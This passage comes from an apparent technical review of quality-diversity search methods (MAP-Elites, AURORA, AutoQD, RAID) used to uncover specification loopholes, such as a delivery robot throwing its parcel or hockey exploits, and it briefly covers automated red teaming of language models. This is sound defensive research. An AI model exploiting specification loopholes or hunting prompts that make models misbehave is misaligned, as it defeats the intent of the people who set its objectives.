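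With separate grids, a loophole survives if it is the best in its cell in any one of them. If the parcel owner keeps one grid for duration and another for contact share, the carry replaces the throw in the first but not in the second. Each grid gives the owner more elites to review, though many will appear in more than one grid.

Separate grids can still miss an unusual combination. Suppose a loophole is the second-best behavior for its duration and for its contact share. It loses its place in both grids, even if no other behavior combines that duration with that contact share. A joint grid would give it its own cell, but two descriptors with 1,024 cells each need more than a million cells in a joint grid, compared with 2,048 in separate grids.

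Long descriptors may also lower the quality of what the search finds. *AutoQD* describes a test on a simulated two-legged walker, run with three random seeds, in which good solutions became a smaller share of the archive as the number of measurements rose from one to four. If only a fifth of the values on each measurement allow good performance, the shares multiply, so 20 percent of the behavior space is good with one measurement and 0.16 percent with four. This assumes that every measurement affects quality. A measurement unrelated to quality adds cells to the archive but does not make good behaviors rarer.

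### Measuring what the specification leaves out

The specification gives some guidance on what to measure. A loophole satisfies every condition in it, so what makes the behavior unacceptable is usually something the specification does not mention. An owner can list everything a run affects, cross out what the specification already checks, and build descriptors from the rest, which takes less imagination than guessing the loophole.

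The parcel specification, F parcel-in-D ∧ G ¬robot-in-bed, involves two objects and two places, which makes four pairs.

| | Zone D | Flower bed |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel | Must be there at some moment | Not mentioned |
| Robot | Not mentioned | Must never be there |

The two pairs missing from the formula suggest measuring how long the parcel spends above the flower bed and how close the robot comes to zone D. When the robot carries or drags the parcel, it follows the path around the bed and reaches zone D, and the parcel never passes over the bed. When the robot throws the parcel, the parcel crosses the bed and the robot can stay on the near side. Either measurement would separate throwing from carrying and dragging, and an owner could write down both without thinking of throwing.

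The method also works on the sorting program that returned an empty list, which its tests allowed because they never checked the length of the output. Suppose each test list has ten numbers and the descriptor is the length of the output. That program goes into the cell for length 0 and a correct repair goes into the cell for length 10, so the archive keeps both. For the repair that deleted the file of trusted output, the useful descriptor would be the number of files a program changes. Other possible descriptors are memory use, running time, energy use, the objects a robot touches and how it leaves them.

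A measurement that has barely varied across past solutions, like the amount of bone in Mouret and Clune's soft robots, is also a reasonable descriptor, because it pushes the search into regions the optimizer has not explored.

The drawback is that most of what a specification leaves out doesn't matter. The parcel example is unusually small. With 20 objects and 30 places there would be 600 pairs, and the specification might mention five. The other 595 are too many for one grid, and most of them would fill an archive with harmless variety, such as robots that pass closer to or farther from the garden shed. Somebody also has to make the simulator record each quantity, which is easy for positions and hard for things like broken crockery.

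The method also misses loopholes in the quantities that the specification covers. Feldt's specification concerned the forces on the plane and the pilot, so an owner using the method would cross out force. But the trick exploited how the simulator stored force. To catch it, a descriptor would have to record force in another way, such as the value the controller requested before the simulator processed it. Where a bug might corrupt a measurement, it seems worth recording both values.

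### Random measurements

An owner with a long list of measurements and no way to rank them could pick some at random. *Robots that can adapt like animals* tested this on a simulated six-legged robot that had to walk again after losing a leg. Its archive normally sorted ways of walking by the share of time each leg touched the ground. The researchers also built archives from measurements picked at random from a longer hand-made list. The damaged robot recovered almost as well with the random descriptors as with the hand-chosen one. The test did not measure how many distinct ways of walking each archive held, which matters more to someone looking for loopholes.

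Random choice is most useful over many runs. Suppose the list has 60 measurements, only one of which separates the loophole from the intended solutions, and each run uses six drawn at random. Each run then has a 10 percent chance of including the right one. Over 20 runs with a fresh draw each time, the chance that at least one includes it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If an owner instead picks six by judgment and keeps them for all 20 runs, either every run includes the right one or none does.

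The advantage shrinks if the loophole shows up only when two particular measurements appear together. Each run then has less than a 1 percent chance of including both, and the chance that at least one of 20 runs does is about 16 percent. These figures are also upper limits on the chance of finding the loophole, since a search with the right measurements may still not reach it, or another solution may score higher in the same cell.

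Measurements chosen at random still describe the behavior, but numbers unrelated to it are useless as descriptors. *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2025) shows this with a quality-diversity search that used learned competition rules. On robot control tasks, the search did significantly better with real descriptors than with random noise. With noise, it performed about as well as an ordinary genetic algorithm.

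### Why full coverage does not rule out a loophole

Any archive of limited size merges some behaviors. If the parcel robot chooses one of four actions each second for 100 seconds, it has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. An archive with 10,000 cells must put an average of about 10⁵⁶ sequences in each cell. Adding cells lowers this average, but no computer could store or test a noticeable fraction of the sequences.

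The count alone doesn't show that loopholes get lost, since the sequences in a cell could all be trivial variants of one another. Loopholes can get lost because a descriptor ignores whatever its author left out. Suppose the owner records duration, contact share, the parcel's greatest height and its time above the flower bed. A robot that carries the parcel along the path, opens it and drops a teacup on the way could match the ordinary carry on all four. If the owner adds the parcel's weight, a robot that swaps the cup for a stone of equal weight would still match. For any finite list of measurements, we can describe another behavior that matches an intended solution on all of them, as long as the list leaves out something in the world.

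Dropping the grid does not help, because novelty search gives a distance of zero to two behaviors with equal descriptors. An owner could in principle use the complete record of a run as the descriptor. This would separate everything the simulator represents, but almost every run would be unique, so the archive would keep every small variation and nothing would compete. The owner would then have to sort the runs by hand, the work the descriptor was supposed to do. A useful descriptor has to merge the carry that waits five seconds with the one that waits six. Choosing a descriptor therefore means choosing which differences to ignore, and an owner who does not know the loophole might ignore the difference that sets it apart.

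Descriptors that a program learns from data depend less on what a person thought to measure. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, found that learned descriptors produced behaviors novel in more features than hand-coded descriptors did. In sound synthesis, Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*, found significantly greater diversity with automatic descriptors and warned that hand-picked ones may keep a search among familiar sounds. But learned descriptors also reduce a long record to a few numbers, so they too treat some different behaviors as the same.

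Coverage therefore measures only differences in the descriptors that a person or program selected. Suppose the parcel owner fills every cell of a grid for contact share and duration and finds nothing objectionable. This shows that the best behavior found for each combination is acceptable. A loophole could still have been discarded because it scored lower than the behavior kept in its cell, or it could differ from that behavior in a way that neither measurement records.

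## Descriptors learned from data or stated in words

A program can derive a behavior descriptor from records of what solutions did, so that nobody has to pick the measurements. It can also use people's judgments of which solutions look alike, or a language model's answers to a question about each solution. With a good enough descriptor of this kind, the parcel owner might find the throw without having thought about height, contact or the flower bed.

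### AURORA

In 2019, Antoine Cully introduced AURORA, a quality-diversity algorithm that learns its own descriptor, and Grillotti and Cully later extended it. The user supplies a raw record of each run, such as a camera picture, and an encoder compresses it into a short code that serves as the descriptor. Grillotti and Cully's encoder is half of an autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow middle layer. The encoder compresses the record into ten numbers, the other half rebuilds the record from them, and training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt version.

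The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run a batch of solutions and save each one's score and sensor record.
2. Compress each record with the current encoder.
3. Store a solution if its code is far enough from all the codes in the archive, or if it improves on a similar solution that it can replace.
4. Copy and mutate stored solutions to make the next batch.
5. At intervals, train the encoder further on the records in the archive, recompute every stored code, and re-sort the archive.

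The encoder trains at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and so on, because the archive changes fastest at the start. When Grillotti and Cully made the gaps between training rounds much longer, coverage fell.

AURORA does not use a grid, since the codes have no fixed limits and shift with each round of training. Instead, it requires a minimum distance d between stored codes and adjusts d to keep the archive near a target size N:

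d ← d · (1 + K · (n − N))

where n is the current number of solutions and K was 0.000005 in the experiments. With 12,000 solutions and a target of 10,000, d grows by 1 percent per iteration. Every ten iterations, the program takes all the solutions out and adds them back under the new d, and some no longer qualify. A loophole can disappear at this point if its code is close to another solution's.

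Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on three simulated tasks. A wheeled robot explored a maze, and a six-legged robot walked for three seconds. For both, the record was an overhead picture taken at the end of the run, made up of 12,288 numbers. In the third task, a robot arm pushed a puck around a table, and the record was the puck's position at 50 moments. They compared AURORA with a method that used the same kind of archive but had a hand-made descriptor, the final position of the robot or puck, and ran each method 20 times per task.

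AURORA reached nearly as many final positions as the rival method in all three tasks, although nothing in AURORA singled out final position. Its solutions scored about as well as the rival's in the maze and walking tasks but worse in the puck task, probably because AURORA looked for many paths to each spot on the table while the rival needed only one good push. AURORA's paths to a given spot were more varied.

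The score in the walking task depended only on the direction the robot faced at the end, so the robot could finish upside down without penalty. In some runs, AURORA found controllers that rolled the robot onto its back. Unlike final position, a picture can distinguish an upturned robot from an upright one in the same place. AURORA covered more of the possible body tilts than the hand-made descriptor did, as long as its code had more than two numbers.

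Others have confirmed that learned descriptors reduce performance only slightly. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) reports a "very small performance loss" for AURORA compared with MAP-Elites. Adding AURORA's learned descriptor to PGA-MAP-Elites also helped a simulated robot adapt to changes in gravity. In sound synthesis, Jónsson and colleagues found that regular retraining kept the search from stagnating. Their best encoder was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most and is much simpler than an autoencoder.

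### AutoQD

An autoencoder learns to rebuild sensor records, which is only loosely connected to telling policies apart. *AutoQD*, by Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, who also devised SQUAD, starts from a mathematical description of the policy itself. The occupancy measure of a policy gives the share of time it spends in each situation s taking each action a:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

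Here P is the probability that the policy is in situation s and takes action a at step t. The factor γ, which was 0.999 in the experiments, gives later steps slightly less weight. Different policies have different occupancy measures if they observe the full situation and base each action on it alone.

A computer cannot store this measure when situations vary continuously, so AutoQD summarizes it with D random waves, 100 in the experiments. Wave i turns each step of a run into the number

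φᵢ(s, a) = √(2/D) · cos(wᵢ · [s; a] + bᵢ)

where [s; a] is the list of sensor readings and actions at that step, and wᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers fixed at the start. AutoQD then averages each wave over all the steps of n runs:

ψ = (1/n) · Σⱼ (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · φ(sₜʲ, aₜʲ)

where j numbers the runs. The result is a list of 100 averages for each policy.

A simplified wave shows why this works. Let x be 1 when the robot is touching the parcel and 0 when it isn't. The wave cos(πx) is then −1 during contact and 1 otherwise. Ignoring γ, the carry touches the parcel 90 percent of the time and averages −0.8, while the throw touches it 50 percent of the time and averages 0. Two policies that spend their time differently will differ on at least some of 100 random waves. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the distance between two such lists approximates the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure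 of the distance between two probability distributions. The error shrinks as the numbers of runs and waves grow.

One hundred numbers are far too many for a grid, so AutoQD reduces them to four with a weighted form of PCA:

desc(π) = Aψ + b

The matrix A picks out the four directions in which the policies in the archive differ most, giving more weight to high-scoring policies. A and b also rescale each direction so that the middle 90 percent of policies fall between −1 and 1. A successor to CMA-ME then searches for good policies in a grid over the four resulting numbers. The search lasts 500 iterations, and AutoQD recomputes A and b from the archive after iterations 20, 50, 100, 200 and 300. The proof covers only the list of 100 averages, so two policies whose lists are far apart can still have nearly the same descriptor.

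### How well AutoQD did

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared methods on six simulated bodies that had to move forward, with three runs per method. The table shows two measures. The QD-score, in units of 10,000, is calculated on a grid of hand-made descriptors, which for most tasks record how often each foot touches the ground. The effective number of behaviors is calculated from how similar the policies in an archive are to one another.

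| Task | QD-score: AutoQD | Hand-made | AURORA | Effective behaviors: AutoQD | Hand-made | AURORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4 | 182.6 | 5.6 | 72.4 | 39.5 | 1.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 | 24.9 | 11.4 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 16.9 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 | 11.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 2.5 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

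AutoQD had the highest QD-score on every task, even though the grid used the hand-made descriptors that had guided one of the methods it was compared with. Part of this lead may come from the optimizer, which was the same for all three methods and worked badly with some descriptors. On BipedalWalker, the best policy found with the hand-made descriptors scored 7, compared with 239 for AutoQD. When Hedayatian and Nikolaidis used the hand-made descriptors with PGA-MAP-Elites, a stronger optimizer, the best policy scored 332. PGA-MAP-Elites also filled about twice as many cells as AutoQD on Walker2d and about 1.5 times as many on HalfCheetah. The effective number of behaviors slightly favors AutoQD, because this measure uses the same kind of random waves as AutoQD does.

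Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also claim that AutoQD can potentially discover unexpected variations. To look for them, they took the top-scoring fifth of each archive, picked ten policies that were far apart in the learned behavior space, and watched them. One BipedalWalker policy sat on its back leg and crawled forward with small movements of the front one. Another stood tall and hardly bent its legs. A swimming robot bent itself into a U and then shot upward. AutoQD found the seated crawl without anyone having to write a descriptor for sitting, though someone who had asked for a walking robot might well call it a loophole.

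This gives the claim some support, but Hedayatian and Nikolaidis did not record beforehand what they expected to see. They also did not plant a known loophole to test whether AutoQD would find it, so the experiment cannot show how many odd behaviors the archive missed.

AutoQD found a narrow range of behaviors on two of the tasks. In HalfCheetah, it filled much of its archive with policies that slid along near the ground using small, rapid leg movements. In Walker2d, it concentrated on foot movements, and none of the policies that Hedayatian and Nikolaidis watched took large steps. They think that the search found these stable behaviors early and that a descriptor of only four numbers then captured little except their variants. Once the archive consists mostly of slides, PCA picks the directions in which slides differ, so the search is rewarded for finding more slides. They suspected that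 the weights favoring high-scoring policies made this worse, but removing them made no significant difference on Walker2d over eight runs.

### Learning from human comparisons

Instead of letting the data determine which differences matter, a program can ask people. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, train a descriptor on simple comparisons. A judge sees three solutions and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. The program represents each solution by a short code z and adjusts the codes to reduce

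L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is the distance between two codes, z₂ belongs to the solution that the judge found more similar, and m is a safety margin. Suppose that the parcel owner says the drag is more like the carry than the throw is. If the carry's code is 0.5, the drag's 0.7 and the throw's 0.4, then with m = 0.1 the loss is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. Training changes the descriptor until the throw is at least 0.1 farther from the carry than the drag is.

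The program starts with comparisons of random solutions, which are usually poor. As MAP-Elites finds better ones, the program collects new comparisons from the archive, retrains the descriptor, and restarts the search from the current solutions.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that had to reach as many positions as possible and on a robot in a maze. They calculated the similarity judgments from the true final positions instead of asking people. The table gives QD-scores on a scale of 0 to 100, measured on a grid of true positions. "Found" counts every solution from the search, and "kept" counts only those in the final archive. For AURORA, each column shows the best of four versions.

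| Descriptor | Arm: found | Arm: kept | Maze: found | Maze: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Learned from comparisons | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| AURORA | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

The search found almost as much variety with comparisons as with the true positions, but in the maze its archive kept only about half of that variety. The discarded solutions could easily include a loophole. If the owner saves the record of every successful run, a program can re-sort the runs with a later descriptor without repeating any simulations.

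The calculated judgments made the test easy because they were already based on position, the feature that mattered. For a harder test, Ding and colleagues generated images from 100 short text prompts, a task with no agreed descriptor. DreamSim, a model trained on human similarity judgments, supplied the judgments. They compared the results with the best of an equal number of images generated from random starting points. In a blind study, 66.7 percent of responses rated the new method's images as more diverse, while 24.8 percent rated the other set as more diverse. The new method's images were preferred in 58.4 percent of responses and the other set in 31.9 percent. Both sets matched the prompts about equally well.

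With 100 more complicated prompts, each describing two objects, people judged the more varied set of images more accurate 52.8 percent of the time and the other set 40.6 percent. The image generator often mixed up the two objects' features, for example by giving the car the clock's color, and varied attempts were more likely to include a correct one. This suggests that variety can help satisfy a specification as well as show where it is incomplete.

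*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also learns a descriptor from people's answers and uses it in MAP-Elites. On simulated control tasks, the learned descriptors matched human requirements much better than descriptors learned from the data alone. Both methods can use judges who notice the important difference but can't name it.

Ding and colleagues found that the QD-score rose with the number of comparisons and closely followed the descriptor's accuracy on comparisons it had not trained on. An owner can use that accuracy to decide whether to collect more comparisons. But it measures only agreement with the judge, so it would stay high if the judge consistently overlooked a loophole.

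### Asking a language model

Quality-diversity through AI feedback uses a language model as the judge. The user writes a question about the solutions in ordinary words, and the model's answer becomes a measurement. The parcel owner could give the model a written log of each run and ask, "Does the robot handle the parcel with care?" If the model gives a 90 percent probability of "yes" for the carry and 20 percent for the throw, the two go into different cells of a grid with five intervals.

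"Care" names something the owner worries about rather than a particular way to go wrong, so it covers throwing, kicking, dropping and perhaps tricks the owner has never imagined. Measuring the parcel's height only helps with tricks that involve height. Most people could list a few worries about a task, such as damage, mess, noise and annoyed neighbors, without knowing how a robot might cause them.

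The model's answers depend on what the log records. If the log lists only where the robot and the parcel were at the start and the end, the model cannot determine that the parcel flew. If it records that the parcel traveled four meters in under a second while the robot stood still, the model has to infer what happened. The wording of the question also matters, since "Is the delivery successful?" would probably get the same answer for both behaviors. A model can also label solutions instead of rating them, as the second model did when Moussa and colleagues sorted database queries by approach.

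Researchers already use language to define variety in red teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a system misbehave. Rainbow Teaming applies MAP-Elites to language models, sorting test prompts into a grid of categories fixed in advance. The grid is easy to read, but it has no cell for a category nobody wrote down, so prompts that expose a new kind of weakness are put in an ill-fitting cell or lost. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, instead group prompts by similarity. They compared two measures of similarity on 3,139 prompts. Sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, produced groups that mostly stayed on one topic. A model that judges whether one text implies another produced a few large groups with mixed topics when combined with a grouping rule that links prompts through chains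 of similar neighbors. They then ran each version of the search ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run. Variety among the highest-scoring prompts declined in every version, and having more groups did not reliably preserve it. A method without a grid can therefore make room for an unforeseen category, but whether it does depends on how it measures similarity.

### Does the owner still need foresight?

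A learned descriptor can miss a loophole, even though the program chooses the measurements and nobody has to foresee the loophole, because an encoder mostly captures whatever varies most in its data and a new loophole is usually rare. Suppose the archive holds 1,000 successful deliveries, ten of which are throws. Each record has a waiting time with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a second number that is 1 if the parcel flew and 0 if it didn't. The variance of the waiting time is 0.2² = 0.04, and the variance of the second number is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If throwers wait about as long as carriers and the descriptor has room for one number, PCA keeps the waiting time and drops the flight. Throws would have to make up more than 4 percent of the archive for PCA to keep the flight instead, which is unlikely if the descriptor keeps merging them with carries.

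Ding and colleagues similarly object that when descriptors are learned from data alone, the main variation among current solutions may not be the kind that leads to new and better ones. They cite *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) as an example of a method that needs an explicit mechanism to guide the search.

One possible remedy is a longer code, which leaves room for rarer features, and AURORA's variety in body tilt increased once the code had more than two numbers. Another is to put all measurements on the same scale before compressing them. The flight would then count as much as the waiting time, but so would every irrelevant measurement.

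Another remedy uses the encoder's errors. In the example, an encoder that ignores flight predicts the average value, 0.01, for every run. Its squared error is 0.0001 for a carry and about 0.98 for a throw, nearly 10,000 times larger. Grillotti and Cully tried choosing parents with large errors. This raised coverage early in the maze and walking tasks, but coverage later fell in the walking task. They suspect that the archive filled with unusual solutions that degraded the encoder's training. An owner could avoid this by using the error only to pick runs to look at, not to guide the search.

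Learned and worded descriptors, like generic ones, don't help if the record leaves out what makes the behavior unacceptable. The upturned robots showed up because a camera was filming them, and a record of positions alone would have missed them. Choosing what to record therefore still takes some foresight, although much less than choosing a descriptor. Someone with no idea what might go wrong could sensibly decide to film everything, but would have no reason to measure the parcel's height. Filming everything still fails if the trick happens inside the parcel, or if a bug like Feldt's corrupts the record itself.

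Human judges may treat a throw and a carry as alike. An owner who thought only of the parcel's arrival when writing the specification may compare deliveries by where the parcel ends up. Still, noticing a throw on video is much easier than imagining one beforehand. The judge has to be shown a throw, though. If throws make up 1 percent of the archive, about 3 percent of randomly chosen triples contain one, so 1,000 comparisons would include a throw about 30 times. At 0.1 percent, that drops to about three, which may be too few to change the descriptor.

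Judges who had no part in writing the specification should also help, because they are less likely to have overlooked the same things. The gardener would notice damaged flowers, and the person receiving the parcel would worry about the crockery. A language model trained on a lot of text about how people treat parcels might flag the throw when the owner would not. Its judgments could also reflect the owner's assumptions, especially if the owner writes both the question and the log.

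## Diverse search compared with repeated runs of one optimizer

Someone who cannot choose a behavior descriptor can instead run an ordinary optimizer many times, which also requires no archive. Each run uses a different random seed, so the runs may find different solutions, and one of these may exploit a loophole. A diverse search is worth the extra trouble only if it finds loopholes that repeated runs would miss with the same amount of compute.

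### What repeated runs can find

Suppose that one run returns a particular loophole with probability p. If the runs are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one finds it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per run (p) | Chance that 20 runs find it | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

The last column is always close to 3/p, so twenty runs are a reasonable way to look for loopholes that turn up in one run out of ten, but a poor way to look for rarer ones.

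The comparison also depends on how much compute each method uses. If a diverse search uses as much compute as ten ordinary runs and finds the loophole half the time, the ten runs do equally well when p, the chance that a single run finds it, is 6.7 percent. Diverse search is better only for loopholes with a lower p.

The value of p depends on the optimizer as well as on the loophole. If an optimizer always finds the higher-scoring carry, p is zero for the throw, and repeated runs will never produce it. A weaker optimizer that sometimes settled on the throw would be more useful to the owner.

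The formula counts only the solution that each run returns. A robot that ends up carrying the parcel may have thrown it a few times during training, so anyone relying on repeated runs should save every success along the way. This takes little extra effort and can make the baseline much stronger.

### Twenty runs against a hockey goalie

Electronic Arts compared repeated runs with a diverse search on a development version of its ice hockey game NHL 26. Playtesters spend hours looking for exploits, which are tricks that beat the computer-controlled goalie too reliably. These are loopholes because the goals count but the designers don't want players to score that way. The playtesters have to test the goalie again whenever the developers change it. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tried to automate part of this work in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*.

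They trained a policy to control one attacker against the goalie, using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that encourages varied actions. The policy used the same buttons and sticks as a human player. It could act only every fifth frame, and the program smoothed its stick movements, so that a person could copy what it learned. It received a reward for each goal, with extra rewards for moving the puck closer to the goal and for taking promising shots. Training stopped when the policy scored on 90 percent of its attempts or had not improved for 50,000 steps.

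Fuchs and colleagues ran this setup 20 times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Nine runs ended with a snapshot from the left side of the goal, and 11 ended with a backhand shot from the right. To find a third strategy this way, the developers would have to change the goalie so that neither shot worked. If they were happy with the two strategies, they would need some other way to exclude them from the search.

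### Withholding the reward for known strategies

Their method, RAID, makes the optimizer ignore them by changing the reward. It trains one policy after another and keeps a list of the strategies found so far. Policy i earns

rᵢ(z) = r(z) if strategy z differs from every strategy on the list, and 0 otherwise

where r is the ordinary reward. In the hockey game, a strategy consists of the type of shot and the place from which the player takes it. Two strategies count as similar if they use the same type of shot from places no more than two meters apart. When a policy has finished training, the program lets it score 100 goals, and adds the average position and the most common type of shot to the list. It leaves out strategies that score on fewer than 10 percent of attempts.

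RAID keeps the measure of difference fixed while each policy trains, unlike DOMiNO, which trains its policies together. Fuchs and colleagues chose this partly for stability and partly because a playtester with no knowledge of reinforcement learning can understand and change a two-meter radius. A playtester can also put strategies on the list before the search starts, such as ones the designers accept or exploits they could not fix.

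In the parcel example, this helps to find a runner-up. Suppose that RAID describes a delivery by its contact share and treats deliveries within 0.2 of each other as similar. The first policy learns the carry, which has a contact share of 0.9. The second policy earns nothing for a contact share above 0.7. A carry can get its contact share below 0.7 only by waiting until the delivery takes more than 51 seconds, which lowers its score to under 0.49. The throw now scores highest, so an optimizer that never returned it before will return it.

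The result still depends on the descriptor. If RAID described deliveries by duration and treated those within ten seconds of each other as similar, the entry for the carry would also rule out the throw, which takes only five seconds longer. The second policy would learn to wait just over ten seconds and then carry the parcel.

RAID also finds a loophole only when the loophole scores higher than everything else that still earns a reward, whereas MAP-Elites keeps a loophole if it is the best solution in its cell. RAID may therefore need many iterations, each a full training run, to reach a low-scoring loophole.

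### Ten strategies in ten iterations

With ten iterations, RAID found ten hockey strategies, including the two from the repeated runs. Fuchs and colleagues showed the results of their first use of the method to the development team, and six of the strategies matched exploits that playtesters had already found by hand. The experiment used an outdated version of the game that still contained these exploits. Fuchs and colleagues do not say which exploits these were, to avoid helping players cheat.

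The strategies differed in the skating as well as the shot. Two of them ended with shots from almost the same place, one a backhand and the other a snapshot, but the player approached from opposite sides. The descriptor covered only the shot, but different shots required different skating beforehand.

They also ran RAID for 30 iterations, which took 48 hours. All of the first ten policies scored on more than 10 percent of their attempts, but only 9 of the next 20 did, including 3 of the last 11. This decline is a rough sign of when to stop, but it does not show that few strategies are left. The optimizer might be unable to find the remaining ones, or they might lie within two meters of a strategy on the list.

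### Strategies that the descriptor did not fit

Some policies scored without shooting, which surprised Fuchs and colleagues. These goals caused a bug because the program recorded a strategy only when the player took a shot. An unrecorded strategy would keep its reward and could come back in every later iteration. Fuchs and colleagues fixed the bug by using the puck's last position before the goal when there was no shot.

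The search found a way of scoring that its designers had left out of their descriptor, which is encouraging for someone looking for unknown loopholes. The policy found it because a goal without a shot earned the full reward for a goal. But the program could not record it correctly, and Fuchs and colleagues found the problem by looking at the results.

Another policy learned two strategies, shooting from one of two places depending on where the player started. The program averaged the shot positions, and about a third of the shots were more than two meters from the average, so later policies could still earn rewards for shooting from those places. In an extreme case, if a policy split its shots evenly between two places more than four meters apart, most of them could be more than two meters from the average, and the next policy could learn exactly the same behavior. Fuchs and colleagues suggest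 grouping the shots into clusters instead of averaging them.

The two RAID experiments, which started from different seeds, found similar strategies, but each found at least one that the other missed. Developers therefore can't be sure they have fixed an exploit just because a second search doesn't find it. If RAID finds an exploit in half of all searches while it is still in the game, a single search after a failed fix would miss it half the time. The chance that five searches would all miss it is 3 percent, but at 14 hours each, they would take about three days.

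Testing the old policy against the new goalie does not work either, because a small change to the goalie can make the policy fail without closing the loophole. A playtester still has to try the trick by hand. People also have to decide which strategies are exploits, since RAID does not distinguish a clever shot the designers intended from one they would want to remove.

### How much the hockey experiment proves

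The hockey experiment tests almost directly whether diverse search finds successes that repeated runs of one optimizer miss. Its evidence is good but limited.

If a strategy appears in none of 20 runs, its chance of appearing in any one run could still be fairly high. If that chance were 14 percent, 20 runs would miss the strategy 5 percent of the time, so the experiment rules out only values above about 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. Because each run returns only one strategy, the same limit applies to the combined chance of all strategies other than the snapshot and the backhand. If the eight additional strategies share at most 14 percent, they average less than 1.8 percent each. It would take about 170 runs to have a 95 percent chance of finding one particular strategy with that probability.

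The experiment did not give the two methods equal computing time. RAID's ten iterations took 14 hours. The 20 ordinary runs took between 16 and 152 minutes each, or between 7.6 and 48.4 hours in total, so they may have had more time than RAID or only about half as much. Even if they had only half as much, doubling the number of runs would probably not have changed the result much, because the runs ended so consistently in the same two places.

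The baseline also counted only the strategy each run settled on. A policy that ended with the backhand may have scored in other ways earlier in training, and saving those goals would have made repeated runs look better.

The six matches show that RAID finds what playtesters call exploits, which is a stronger result than a high diversity score. Even if both strategies from the ordinary runs were among the six, those runs would have missed at least four exploits that RAID found. But because all six are rediscoveries, they cannot show that RAID finds exploits that people miss. A better test would count the exploits that playtesters confirmed only after RAID found them, and the known exploits that RAID failed to find.

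### When the optimizer gets stuck

In the hockey game, SAC scored easily but kept scoring in the same ways. On a deceptive problem, an optimizer can fail to find any success at all. Feiden and Garcke (2023), in *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, tested this with 100 randomly generated mazes on a 6 × 6 grid. An agent that failed to reach the goal within 72 steps got a higher score the closer it ended up to the goal in a straight line, even if it was stuck in a dead end.

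They gave each method 14.4 million simulated steps per maze and repeated the experiment with six seeds. Besides SAC, they tested an evolution strategy, which adds random noise to a network many times and moves the network in the direction that raised the score. One variant of it rewarded novelty instead of the score, and another rewarded both. They also tested MAP-Elites and a version with no grid, called Voronoi-Elites. The table shows how often each method returned a solution and how often it found one at any point. The two numbers are the same for methods with an archive because reaching the goal earns the highest possible score, so an agent that solves the maze can be replaced only by another that also solves it.

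| Method | Descriptor | Returned a solution | Came across one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 16.3% | 18.3% |
| Evolution strategy, score only | None | 17.7% | 60% |
| Evolution strategy, novelty only | Final position | 19.7% | 64.2% |
| Evolution strategy, both | Final position | 21.9% | 63.5% |
| MAP-Elites | Final position | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Voronoi-Elites | Final position | 94.2% | 94.2% |

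The evolution strategy that optimized only the score escaped the trap and found a solution in 60 percent of cases, but it often lost the solution again and returned one in fewer than 18 percent. Saving every solution it found would have more than tripled its success rate, although the archives would still have done much better.

The formula for repeated runs can mislead when applied to averages like these. If SAC had a 16.3 percent chance of solving each maze, at least one of six runs would solve a given maze 66 percent of the time. But SAC might instead solve the same 16 easy mazes every time, in which case repeating it would add nothing. An average over many tasks does not distinguish the two cases. Finding out whether more runs would help requires repeating them on the task in question.

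Voronoi-Elites keeps a fixed number of solutions, 72 in this experiment. When it adds a new one, it finds the two that behave most alike and removes the one with the lower score. Every 20 generations, it repeats this removal until only 20 solutions remain, then lets the population grow back. Feiden and Garcke found that these "extinction events" helped the search to explore, although they don't know why. The drawback for anyone looking for loopholes is that extinctions deliberately discard varied solutions.

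The choice of descriptor mattered less than the choice of algorithm. MAP-Elites solved 86.8 percent of the mazes with either final position or direction of movement as the descriptor, whereas Pugh and colleagues had found that direction alone failed in their much harder gauntlets. Yet the QD-scores differed greatly, with final position the lowest of the MAP-Elites versions and direction the highest. Feiden and Garcke conclude that QD-score is a poor guide to whether an algorithm can escape a trap. Most new quality-diversity algorithms are designed to improve QD-score, so an owner cannot assume that the algorithm with the best published score is also the best at reaching a hidden success.

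### Testing a finished policy

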